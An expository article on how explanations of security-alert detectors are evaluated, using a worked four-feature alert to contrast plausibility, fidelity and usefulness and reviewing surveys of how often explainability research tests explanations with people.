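# How AI explanations are validated: plausibility checks, fidelity tests and trials with security staff

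## Explanations of security alerts and what can be tested about them

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of machine learning that explains why a model gave a particular output. In computer security, the explanation usually accompanies an alert. A detector scores a file, log-in, email or network connection, and if the score is above a threshold, it sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. An analyst on the team then decides whether to close, investigate or escalate the alert, a first decision called triage. Testing the detector's accuracy doesn't show whether analysts should rely on its explanations during triage, so the explanations need separate tests.

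An alert with a score of 0.90 goes ahead of one at 0.60 in the queue, but the analyst still has to work out which machine to isolate and which log to open, and cannot tell from the score whether the detector reacted to something irrelevant. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that people usually have relevant knowledge of their field, but can use it to accept or reject a prediction only if they understand the reasons behind it. In *SoK*, a survey of explanation in computer security, Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022) add a legal reason for explanations. Courts do not admit a model's output as evidence unless a forensic analyst can justify how it links to the case.

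Many systems, such as postal sorting machines, need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that the need arises when the formal problem leaves out part of what people want, which they call incompleteness. One of their examples is safety, where nobody can list in advance every situation in which a system may fail. Malware detection fits this description fairly well, because the detector is trained to separate files that someone has already labelled, while the SOC wants to catch attackers who will later change their tools.

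Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation of some aspect of a model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour in terms that a human can understand. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, use a narrower definition that suits alerts. Given an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_d)$ and a prediction $f(x) = y$, an explanation method determines why the model selected $y$ and returns an attribution, which is a vector $r = (r_1, \ldots, r_d)$ with one relevance value for each feature. A positive value marks a feature that pushed towards the prediction, and a negative value marks one that pushed against it. Under both definitions, an explanation has to describe the model. A paragraph on why scripts in documents are dangerous may be true without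 explaining why a particular detector raised a particular alert.

### A worked alert

Take a detector with four yes/no features, each worth 1 when present and 0 when absent:

- M: a document launched a script.
- D: the machine contacted a newly registered domain.
- N: the log-in happened at night.
- S: the alert came from sensor 7.

The score is

$$f = 0.05 + 0.10M + 0.10D + 0.15MD + 0.50S$$

and the detector raises an alarm at 0.50 or above. The term $0.15MD$ adds something extra when the script and the new domain occur together, as they do in many intrusions that begin with a malicious attachment. N does not appear in the formula. S is an artefact, a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the threat. Perhaps the people who assembled that data recorded most of their attacks through sensor 7. Whatever the cause, S alone brings the score to 0.55, so this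 detector raises an alarm on anything that sensor 7 reports.

Suppose an alert has all four features and a score of 0.90. Explanation A ranks the features in the order M, D, N, S, while explanation B ranks them S, M, D, N.

An analyst would find explanation A more convincing than B, which starts with a sensor's serial number. A reads like an attack: someone opened a document at night, a script ran, and the machine contacted a domain registered the previous week.

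### How four methods compute attributions

The simplest method takes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as one feature changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied it to image classifiers, using a single backward pass through the network to get a value for every pixel and displaying the values as a picture called a saliency map. For the alert above, if we treat the formula as smooth, the gradient for M is $0.10 + 0.15D$, which is 0.25 when D is present. D also gets 0.25, N gets 0 and S gets 0.50. These add up to 1.00, although the four features together raised the score by only 0.85, from 0.05 to 0.90, because the gradient counts the interaction twice, once for M and once for D.

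Gradients can also miss a feature that affects the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, reaching 1 at $x = 1$ and staying flat after that. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so it attributes none of the change to $x$, the model's only feature. The same failure can occur in a detector whose score levels off near its maximum, where it would affect the most confident alerts.

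Their remedy is Integrated Gradients. The user picks a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and the method adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With an all-zero baseline, the gradient for M at a point $\alpha$ along the line is $0.10 + 0.15\alpha$, which averages 0.175. D also gets 0.175, N gets 0 and S gets 0.50. The attributions now sum to 0.85, because Integrated Gradients always distributes exactly the difference between the input's score and the baseline's.

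LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many copies of the input with some features switched off, runs the model on each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. The formula's coefficients are the attributions. They depend on how the explainer weights the copies, even when the model stays the same. If LIME used all sixteen combinations of the four features with equal weight, M and D would each get 0.175. If every missing feature cut a copy's weight to a quarter, they would each get 0.22, because most of the weight in estimating M's effect would then fall on copies that include D, and vice versa. With this second weighting, the formula would also give 0.894 for the alert, where the detector gives 0.90.

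SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Write $v(T)$ for the score when only the features in the set $T$ are present, and $n$ for the number of features. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \not\ni i} \frac{|T|!\,(n - |T| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

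The same quantity has a friendlier description. Add the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the score rises when $i$ enters, and average over all orders. Four features have 24 orders. Against an all-zero baseline:

- M enters before D in 12 orders and adds 0.10. In the other 12 it enters after D and adds 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25. The average is 0.175.
- D plays the same part in the formula as M, so it also gets 0.175.
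- N adds nothing in any order and gets 0.
- S adds 0.50 in every order and gets 0.50.

The four values sum to 0.85. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) lists three properties for checking this arithmetic: the values must add up to the change from the baseline, a feature the model never uses must get zero, and two features with interchangeable roles and equal values must get equal credit.

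Computing every order is impractical for a detector with hundreds of features, but Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression yields Shapley values with a particular set of weights. For four features, a combination gets a weight of 1/4 if one or three features are present and 1/8 if two are present. The combinations with no features and with all four get infinite weight, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly in those two cases.

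| Method, applied to the alert | M | D | N | S | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the alert | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients, all-zero baseline | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| LIME, a quarter of the weight per missing feature | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

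All five rows agree with explanation B, up to the tie between M and D. But the model is tiny, and the agreement depends on the baseline. Suppose the SOC had picked an ordinary quiet event from sensor 7 as its baseline, so that S is 1 in the baseline too. The starting score would then be 0.55, M and D would still get 0.175 each, and S would get zero. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the artefact would be missing from the explanation, which would now cover why this alert scored higher than other events from sensor 7.

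The definition of $v(T)$ matters as much. Lundberg and Lee define it as the expected score given the known features, which depends on correlations in the data. Sundararajan and Najmi show that a feature the model ignores can then receive credit. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but this version of the Shapley value gave the other seven non-zero scores. In the worked alert, N could receive credit this way if night-time log-ins in the training data mostly came through sensor 7.

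Attribution methods disagree more visibly on real detectors. Warnecke and colleagues (2019) explained one prediction of a system that searches source code for vulnerabilities, and found two variables that counted towards the prediction under one method and against it under LIME. Later work has not resolved the problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a comparison of six of them on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings). The survey itself concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports an attribution should also report the baseline and the other choices behind it. For a SOC, this means that "we use SHAP" does not fully describe an explainer.

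### Plausibility, fidelity and usefulness

If explanation methods disagree, someone has to decide which explanation to rely on. An explanation can be good in one of three ways without being good in the others. Plausibility is how reasonable it looks to a person, given what that person already believes. Fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the model does; other writers call this faithfulness, correctness or descriptive accuracy. Usefulness is how much it improves a person's decisions on a real task.

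Explanation A is plausible but has poor fidelity. It places N, which the formula never uses, above S, which contributes 0.50 of the 0.85. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a class of systems whose design makes this failure likely. A classifier makes a decision, and a separate text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a sentence to explain it. The sentence will probably read well, because the generator was trained to imitate human explanations, but nothing guarantees that it reflects how the classifier decided. A generator trained on a SOC's old tickets will very likely mention the script and the new domain, whatever drove the score. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the reader takes it for the model's real reasoning, as a judge might when looking at a prediction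 of reoffending.

The reverse also happens. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, on 20 photographs selected so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to call an animal a wolf if the background was snow, and LIME duly highlighted the snow. As an account of what makes an animal a wolf this is absurd. As an account of the classifier it was right, and it was useful too. Of 27 graduate students who saw ten predictions, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. (The same students answered twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change.)

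Security detectors can rely on irrelevant features even when nobody has planted them in the data. Warnecke and colleagues examined four detectors, two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable code, and in all four they found features unrelated to security that contributed strongly to the predictions. Nadeem and colleagues, who used explanations in 2022 to debug a detector of network attacks, are more guarded about the benefit. They show cases where the explanations helped and others where a model's designer might draw a misleading conclusion from them.

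An odd-looking explanation can mean that the model reasons oddly or that the explainer is wrong, and Nauta and colleagues note in their review that nobody can tell which by inspection. An analyst who sees B on the screen therefore cannot tell from B alone whether the detector or the explainer is broken.

An explanation can help people without describing the model at all. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its decision. It highlights random content words when the decision is correct and random punctuation marks when the decision is wrong. Users soon trust the decisions with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, and their performance improves, even though the highlights don't show which words mattered. The case is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often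 the model is right will improve users' results, so a successful user trial is not evidence of fidelity.

An explanation can also be accurate but too long to be useful. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, users can't be expected to understand why the model made it, even if they can see every weight. Warnecke and colleagues think the problem is worse in security than in computer vision, because an analyst can take in a whole image at once but not a large set of features. Their PDF detector uses 135 features. A correct list of all 135 scores would have excellent fidelity, but an analyst with a queue of alerts would probably read only the first few.

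An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. Nadeem and colleagues distinguish the model's users, such as analysts, from its designers, who build and check it. B is very useful to a designer because it points directly to the fault. An analyst doing triage learns from B that the score deserves little trust, but still has to find out whether the script and the domain belong to an attack.

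Fidelity is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a thorough search can always find inputs on which the two disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg criticize researchers for repeatedly publishing such counterexamples as if each were conclusive, and ask instead for measures of whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. Such measures would suit a SOC, which needs an explainer that works for one detector and a known range of alerts, not a judgment of SHAP in general.

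### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of testing an explanation by who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing real tasks. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose patients, the experimenter measures how well doctors diagnose patients with it. In a SOC, analysts would triage alerts with and without the explanation, and the experimenter would count the attacks they miss and the false alarms they escalate. If experts' time is scarce, they can do a shorter or partial version of the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want experimenters to use a demanding baseline, the help users would get from an explanation written by another person.

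In human-grounded evaluation, lay people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. This costs less and allows many more participants, but the choice of task can decide the result. In one design that Doshi-Velez and Kim propose, people see two explanations and choose the better one. Most would presumably pick A over B. In another, forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. If the input is an alert with M, D and N but without S, someone who has learned from A that M and D matter most will predict an alarm and be wrong, since the score is 0.40, while someone who has learned from B that S matters most has a better chance of getting it right. Two tests at the same level, with the same participants, could therefore rank the explanations in opposite orders, because the first measures plausibility and the second comes much closer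 to measuring fidelity.

The third level, functionally-grounded evaluation, involves no people. It uses a computed proxy for quality, such as the length of the explanation or the change in the model's output when the tester alters the features that the explanation ranks highly. Proxies are fast and repeatable, but they have to measure the right thing. A proxy based on length cannot distinguish A from B, because each lists four features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of explanation in question, but they also allow it for immature methods and when experiments on people would be unethical.

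Nauta and colleagues collect arguments against that order of precedence: participants in user studies favour simple explanations close to what they already expect, which penalises methods that may describe the network more accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human judgements of quality out of fidelity tests entirely, arguing that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would not have needed the explanation. They seem to be right about fidelity, and the choice between A and B shows why. The argument does not apply to usefulness, because no proxy can establish that analysts miss fewer attacks, and Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves list the question of which proxies suit which real-world applications as an open problem. Security researchers seldom test explanations with the people meant to use them: 58% of the studies that Nadeem and colleagues reviewed set out to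 assist users such as analysts, but user studies took place in only 14% of cases.

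## What evidence researchers usually offer

The 14% figure for security is one of several counts of how researchers test explanations. Across these counts, the share of papers that include a study with people ranges from 0.7% to 28%, mostly because reviewers searched for and selected papers differently.

### How many papers measure anything

Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers published between 2014 and 2020 at twelve large conferences on AI, data mining, language and vision. They looked for words such as "explain" and "interpretable", found 606 papers, and kept 361 that introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method. Their percentages are based on the 312 papers that introduced a method.

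Of those 312 papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing examples that the author may have picked after seeing the results. Quantitative evaluation appeared in 58% and a user study in 22%, and some papers had both. An earlier review cited by Nauta and colleagues found that only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 included any evaluation beyond toy examples. Practice had probably improved since then, though Nauta and colleagues admit that choosing papers from leading conferences may have raised their numbers.

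A quantitative evaluation may test a property other than fidelity. Nauta and colleagues sorted the tests by twelve properties of an explanation. The table's last column applies each property to the worked alert.

| Property | Question | In the worked alert |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Does the explanation match the model? | A ranks N, which the formula never uses, above S |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour does it cover? | The Shapley values account for the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.90 but hide the interaction of M and D |
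| Consistency | Do identical inputs get identical explanations? | Two runs of LIME on different random copies may disagree |
| Continuity | Do similar inputs get similar explanations? | Switching N off should leave the other scores alone |
| Contrastivity | Does it show why this result occurred and not another? | Without S the score would be 0.40, with no alarm |
| Covariate complexity | Can a person understand the features? | "Sensor 7" is readable, "feature 4113" is not |
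| Compactness | How long is it? | Four scores here, 135 for the PDF detector |
| Composition | What is its format? | A ranked list, a chart or a sentence |
| Confidence | Does it include a measure of certainty? | A margin of error on each score |
| Context | Does it suit the reader's needs and expertise? | B suits a designer better than an analyst |
| Coherence | Does it fit what the reader already believes? | A does, B does not |
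| Controllability | Can the reader correct it or interact with it? | An analyst hides S and asks for a new ranking |

Correctness here means fidelity, and coherence means plausibility. Most papers that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties, and 73 covered just one, often coherence.

Suppose an expert marks M and D as the features that ought to matter, and the researcher scores each explanation by how many of its top two features the expert marked. Explanation A gets 2 out of 2 and explanation B gets 1 out of 2. A paper that reported these scores would count towards the 58%, even though explanation A scores higher and misdescribes the detector.

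Many papers at the main machine-learning conferences now claim to test fidelity. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 617 explainability papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, published from 2023 to 2025. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer twenty yes/no questions about what each paper claimed, but did not ask it to judge whether the tests were any good. On average across the conferences, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them.

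Measurement is much rarer in medicine. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024, of which 178 (48%) reported no validation of the explanations. Only 10 fell into the quantitative metrics category, and even there the usual metric, such as the area under the curve, scored the model's predictions, so it would be the same even if the explanation were wrong on every scan. Another 74 studies used mixed methods, usually clinicians' feedback combined with some other check, so 10 understates how many reported a number of some kind.

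### How many involve people

The user studies in Nauta and colleagues' sample seldom included the people who would use the explanations. Only 23% of these studies involved domain experts, or about 16 of the 312 papers (5%). The share of papers with any user study stayed near 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the share offering only anecdotal evidence fell.

Moshkovitz and colleagues estimated that 11% of the newer conference papers included a user study. This sample and the earlier one come from different conferences, so the figures do not establish that user studies have halved since 2020. The same procedure gave 19% and 20% in smaller 2025 samples from CVPR (computer vision) and ACL (language), two conferences that Nauta and colleagues had included. The 11% is also rough, because the language model disagreed with the human check on 12% of answers.

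In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers, or 0.7%, included some kind of human study. They worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of publications and preprints, for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a close synonym. A second search narrowed the results to 253 papers with terms that suggested human evaluation. They read those, excluded 16 as off topic, and counted the human studies among the rest.

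That figure is a minimum. The second search required a word such as "human" or "user" next to a word such as "experiment", "test", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "user study", the usual name for this kind of research, so the search would have missed an abstract announcing "a user study with 30 analysts" unless it also used one of the listed phrases. If 22% of the 18,254 papers had a user study, that would be about 4,000 papers. Suh and colleagues allow for a large error, but point out that even a tenfold correction would raise the figure only to 7%.

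They read the 237 on-topic papers and found no human study in 109 of them (46%), although the wording suggested one. Some authors had compared the output with existing human-written labels, and others claimed that the method was explainable by design and needed no test. Among the 128 papers with a study, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some studies relied on two or three experts, and many recruited college students. Some asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously bad alternative with grammatical errors.

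For security, it is hard to tell which set of papers the 14% with a user study refers to. Nadeem and colleagues read more than 300 papers and selected 75 as representative of their problem areas. Their introduction links the figure to the 58% of works meant to assist users, which would mean about 6 papers had a user study. Later they apply it to the reviewed literature as a whole, which would mean 10 or 11, although those counts round to 13% and 15% of 75.

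The number is small either way, and the median study had 8 participants. Even if explanations made no difference, at least six of eight analysts would do better with them about one time in seven. Nadeem and colleagues attribute the shortage to the cost of analysts' time, and report that researchers often substitute their own qualitative analysis. They also found 17 papers that never specified who the explanation was for, which makes it hard to recruit the right participants. Their sample ends in 2022, and they picked representative works, so the 14% is not an estimate for all security research.

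Cancer researchers consult experts more often. Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed 371 studies and found that 104 used expert or user validation, which is 28% of all the studies and 54% of the 193 with any validation. The share of all studies could be as high as 48% if every mixed design included an expert. But expert or user validation mostly meant asking clinicians whether an explanation agreed with their own reasoning, which tests plausibility.

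### Why the figures differ

| Count | Papers in the denominator | Years | How the reviewers found the studies | Share with a study on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method | 2014–2020 | People read the papers | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability | 2023–2025 | A language model read the papers | 11% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that mentioned the subject | Roughly the last decade | Keyword search, then people read 253 | 0.7% |
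| Nadeem and colleagues | 75 in security, or the part meant to assist users | Mostly 2014–2022 | People read the papers | 14% |
| Fotopoulos and colleagues | 371 in cancer imaging | 2017–2024 | People read the papers | 28% to 48% |

The search method helps explain the outlier. Someone reading a full paper can find a user study anywhere in the text, but a keyword search finds it only if the title or abstract mentions it in the expected words. The share also depends on which papers are counted. Researchers who introduce an explanation method should test it, but many of the 18,254 papers may only apply an existing method to a new problem.

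Moshkovitz and colleagues left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where they note that user studies are more common. "A study on people" can mean a controlled experiment or a conversation with one radiologist. None of the five counts shows how many researchers measured whether people made better decisions, but they must be fewer than those who ran a user study of any kind.

In every review based on reading the papers, most had no user study, and tests with the intended users were rarer still. More than half of recent conference papers do claim a fidelity test, so the figures don't show that hardly anyone tests explanations. For someone choosing an explainer for a SOC, the statement "the authors evaluated the explanations" is therefore nearly uninformative unless the authors specify which property they tested and on whom.

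### What is holding evaluation back

Nauta and colleagues argue that the field needs more automated measurement because user studies are slow and hard to replicate, and because small changes in parameters can produce thousands of different explanations, too many for people to judge. They think automated metrics would let researchers compare methods on equal terms and perhaps train models to score well on those metrics. They catalogued 29 kinds of automated test and recommended using several at once to cover as many of the twelve properties as possible.

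Training on the metrics seems the riskiest part of this programme. Nadeem and colleagues argue against judging detectors by accuracy alone, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies equally to explanation scores. If training rewarded agreement with an expert's list of features, a detector could learn to show M and D in its explanations while still relying on S.

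Suh and colleagues argue that evidence from people is missing. They compare an explanation to a signal, which its sender can't call understood until somebody confirms having received it correctly. Even brief texts in a reader's own language can confuse, yet authors often treat short or plainly worded explanations as obviously clear. Having experts help design a method doesn't replace testing it, because they can be badly overconfident about how well they understand it. This is a good argument about usefulness, but it doesn't address fidelity.

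Moshkovitz and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because researchers have invented methods before deciding what an explanation should achieve. Of the papers they analysed, 77% proposed a new method and 11% claimed to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. In the worked alert, LIME gave M a score of 0.175 with one weighting of the copies and 0.22 with another, and nobody can call either score wrong until someone specifies what it should measure. Fidelity tests have the same problem, because they check different things and a method can pass some but fail others.

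Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, who had used explanation methods. Fifteen said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Twelve had used a quantitative metric and four a user study, while eight had either not evaluated correctness or assumed it because the explanations matched their expectations. Yet 26 of the 34 said the methods had helped them significantly or moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond, and that earlier research found practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

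Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research can't rely on the precedent of deep learning, which succeeded before anyone had a theory of it. They say rising accuracy clearly showed that deep learning was progressing, and explanation research has no equivalent measure. While they accept continued work on new methods, they want authors to state a precise goal and a claim that an experiment could refute. They also want researchers to check automated metrics against people's performance on a particular task before relying on those metrics.

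Of the three diagnoses, the shortage of metrics now looks weakest, because researchers have plenty of metrics and practitioners still don't know how to check an explanation. The case for definitions is stronger, and a SOC can adopt its own definition without waiting for the field to agree on what an explanation is. It could ask, for instance, which single feature's absence would have prevented the alarm. The worked alert scores 0.90 with all four features present, and the alarm threshold is 0.50. Removing M or D alone lowers the score to 0.65, removing N leaves it unchanged, and removing S lowers it to 0.40. The correct answer is therefore S, and an explainer that names any other feature has failed the test. But only a trial can show whether analysts who see that answer miss fewer attacks.

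## Asking whether an explanation looks right

The easiest way to test an explanation is to show it to someone who knows the subject and ask whether it makes sense. To run this plausibility check, researchers comment on a few selected examples, ask experts to rate the explanations, or compute how closely the explanations match features or lines of code that experts marked in advance.

Selected examples can be cherry-picked. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evaluation methods, also warns of confirmation bias, especially when developers judge their own system. Examples can also show where an explainer fails. *Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined two known vulnerabilities, in the programs tcpdump and curl, that a detector had correctly flagged. Each repair changed one line, which none of the five explainers highlighted, and their explanations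 also differed from one another.

Ratings make the judgement more systematic. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), on hate-speech detection, includes a form that shows annotators a text, the words the explainer highlighted and the model's classification. They score plausibility from 1, for irrelevant highlights, to 5, for highlights close to what a person would choose. The form also asks them to score faithfulness from 1 to 5, although the classification is all they see of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues cite research in which scores for the same explanation varied with the task and the participants' cultural background, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the same point about raters' expertise.

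Computed overlap needs no raters once the experts' list exists. Alquliti, Karafili and Kang (2025), in *Evaluating Explanation Quality in X-IDS Using Feature Alignment Metrics*, give formulas for intrusion detection. Write $E_k$ for the top $k$ features in the explanation and $F$ for the experts' list:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E_k \cap F|}{|E_k|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E_k \cap F|}{|F|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,|E_k \cap F|}{|E_k| + |F|}$$

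Suppose again that the experts list M and D for the worked alert. Explanation A has the order M, D, N, S, and explanation B has the order S, M, D, N.

| $k$ | A: precision, recall, $F_1$ | B: precision, recall, $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 0.50, 0.67 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67, 1.00, 0.80 | 0.67, 1.00, 0.80 |

A does better than B at one and two features. They tie at three because the formulas don't account for order within the top three. Whether B is penalized for putting sensor 7 first therefore depends on the choice of $k$.

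### Why agreement does not establish fidelity

Imagine that the SOC replaces the detector with a better one, which ignores the sensor:

$$g = 0.05 + 0.10M + 0.10D + 0.65MD$$

An alert with all four features still scores 0.90. M adds 0.10 if it enters before D and 0.75 if it enters after, so its Shapley value is 0.425. D gets the same, while N and S get zero. For this detector, explanation A is right, apart from the ties, and B is wrong. With the original detector, B was right and A was wrong.

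An expert who sees A next to the alert will give it the same rating in both cases, and its $F_1$ will also be the same, because neither depends on which detector produced the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute an explanation. A plausibility check can refute the claim that an expert would have picked these features, but not the claim that the detector used them.

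| | Detector relies on M and D | Detector relies on S |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation A, which looks sensible | Sound detector, working explainer | Faulty detector, failing explainer |
| Explanation B, which looks odd | Sound detector, failing explainer | Faulty detector, working explainer |

Dembinsky and colleagues illustrate the same four combinations using a picture of a bird. A person who judged the explanation by its looks would reach the right conclusion in only one of them, where a sound model has a faithful explanation. They consider misplaced trust in a flawed model worse than lost trust in a good one. Misplaced trust corresponds to the top right cell of the table, where the explanation describes what the expert expected and hides the model's fault.

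Jacovi and Goldberg exclude both human ratings and expert-made answer lists from fidelity tests. They argue that an explainer should work on wrong predictions as well as right ones, while such lists reflect what the model should have done. This matters a good deal in a SOC, because a false alert involves no attack and so has no features that should have revealed one. Both Alquliti and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues scored explanations only for attacks or vulnerabilities that the detector had classified correctly, so their results don't cover explanations of false alarms, which analysts also have to triage.

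Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, showed that an exact explanation can fail a plausibility check. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, in which each pixel's exact contribution is its value times a weight. The check, called the Pointing Game, tests whether the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box around the digit. The explanations scored 100%. Wang and Wang then changed the weights of the top left corner pixel so that it had the highest attribution for every digit. This raised the classifier's scores for all ten digits equally, so its predictions stayed the same, with an accuracy of 79.51%. The explanations were still exact, but their Pointing Game score fell to 0%.

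The corner pixel never affects which digit the model chooses, so a reader who wants to know why it chose 7 over 1 can ignore that pixel. This makes the explanation less useful to that reader, but the explanation describes the score correctly and still failed the Pointing Game completely. Wang and Wang point out that an edge detector, which ignores the model altogether, would do well on the same test.

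A correct prediction doesn't guarantee sensible reasons either. Wang and Wang altered photographs so slightly that people couldn't see the difference, and an untrained network then classified 99.96% of them correctly. After training, the same network classified 72% of the original photographs correctly. No expert could have listed in advance the features the untrained network used.

More recent work on language also finds that plausibility and fidelity can diverge. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between agreement with human-marked passages and a fidelity measure based on the network's internal circuits. Models based on RoBERTa had some of the best agreement but often poor circuit scores, while several based on BERT, an older related model, showed the opposite.

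### What expert agreement measures in security

Studies of security detectors have used expert agreement to compare explainers and to compare detectors, and have reported it alongside a separate fidelity score. In *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*, Kalakoti, Vaarandi and colleagues (2025) compared explainers for an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences. They trained it to sort alerts from the SOC of Tallinn University of Technology into important and irrelevant, and it classified 3,985 of 4,000 test alerts correctly. The SOC team named five features that determine an alert's significance, including the ID of the detection rule and how often the rule fires per day. The researchers used these five features as the ground truth for judging explanations of 2,000 test alerts.

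They tested LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. In the table below, agreement is the share of the analysts' five features that appear in the explainer's top five. The other two columns measure fidelity. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features and checks whether the output changes in line with their attributions. Monotonicity checks, roughly, whether the output moves steadily as the tester adds features in order of importance.

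| Explainer | Agreement with analysts | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.675 | 0.756 | 78% |
| LIME | 0.525 | 0.421 | 60% |
| SHAP | 0.474 | 0.396 | 64% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.341 | 0.176 | 74% |

The model had about forty features, so a random ranking would have an agreement of about 0.12. All four explainers did much better. Kalakoti and colleagues conclude that the alignment "validates their effectiveness", which claims too much. People had labelled the alerts, and if they used those five features to do so, an accurate network probably relies on them too. But this inference is based on the network's accuracy, and it would need to be checked against the network itself.

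The other two columns contain the evidence for fidelity, and they rank the explainers differently. Faithfulness correlation puts the four explainers in the same order as the analysts' list does, while monotonicity reverses the last three. DeepLIFT comes first on all three measures, so it was a reasonable choice for this network, but it would have been just as reasonable without the analysts' list.

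Kalakoti and colleagues report a second agreement score, the attribution on the analysts' features divided by the total attribution. DeepLIFT averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 25.28, which is impossible for a share between 0 and 1. This probably happened because the formula adds positive and negative attributions, which can bring the total close to zero. If one of the analysts' features has an attribution of 0.50 and a feature outside their set has −0.49, the score is 0.50 / 0.01 = 50. Over 2,000 alerts, the standard error of the average is about 0.57, so the 0.78 is nearly uninformative.

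Alquliti and colleagues compared three detectors by how well their SHAP explanations agreed with lists of expected features. All three were trained on CICIDS2017, a public benchmark of network traffic. The researchers derived a list for each type of attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, and D3FEND, its counterpart for defences. With five features per explanation, average precision was 0.30 for a deep neural network, 0.17 for a hybrid network and 0.09 for a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

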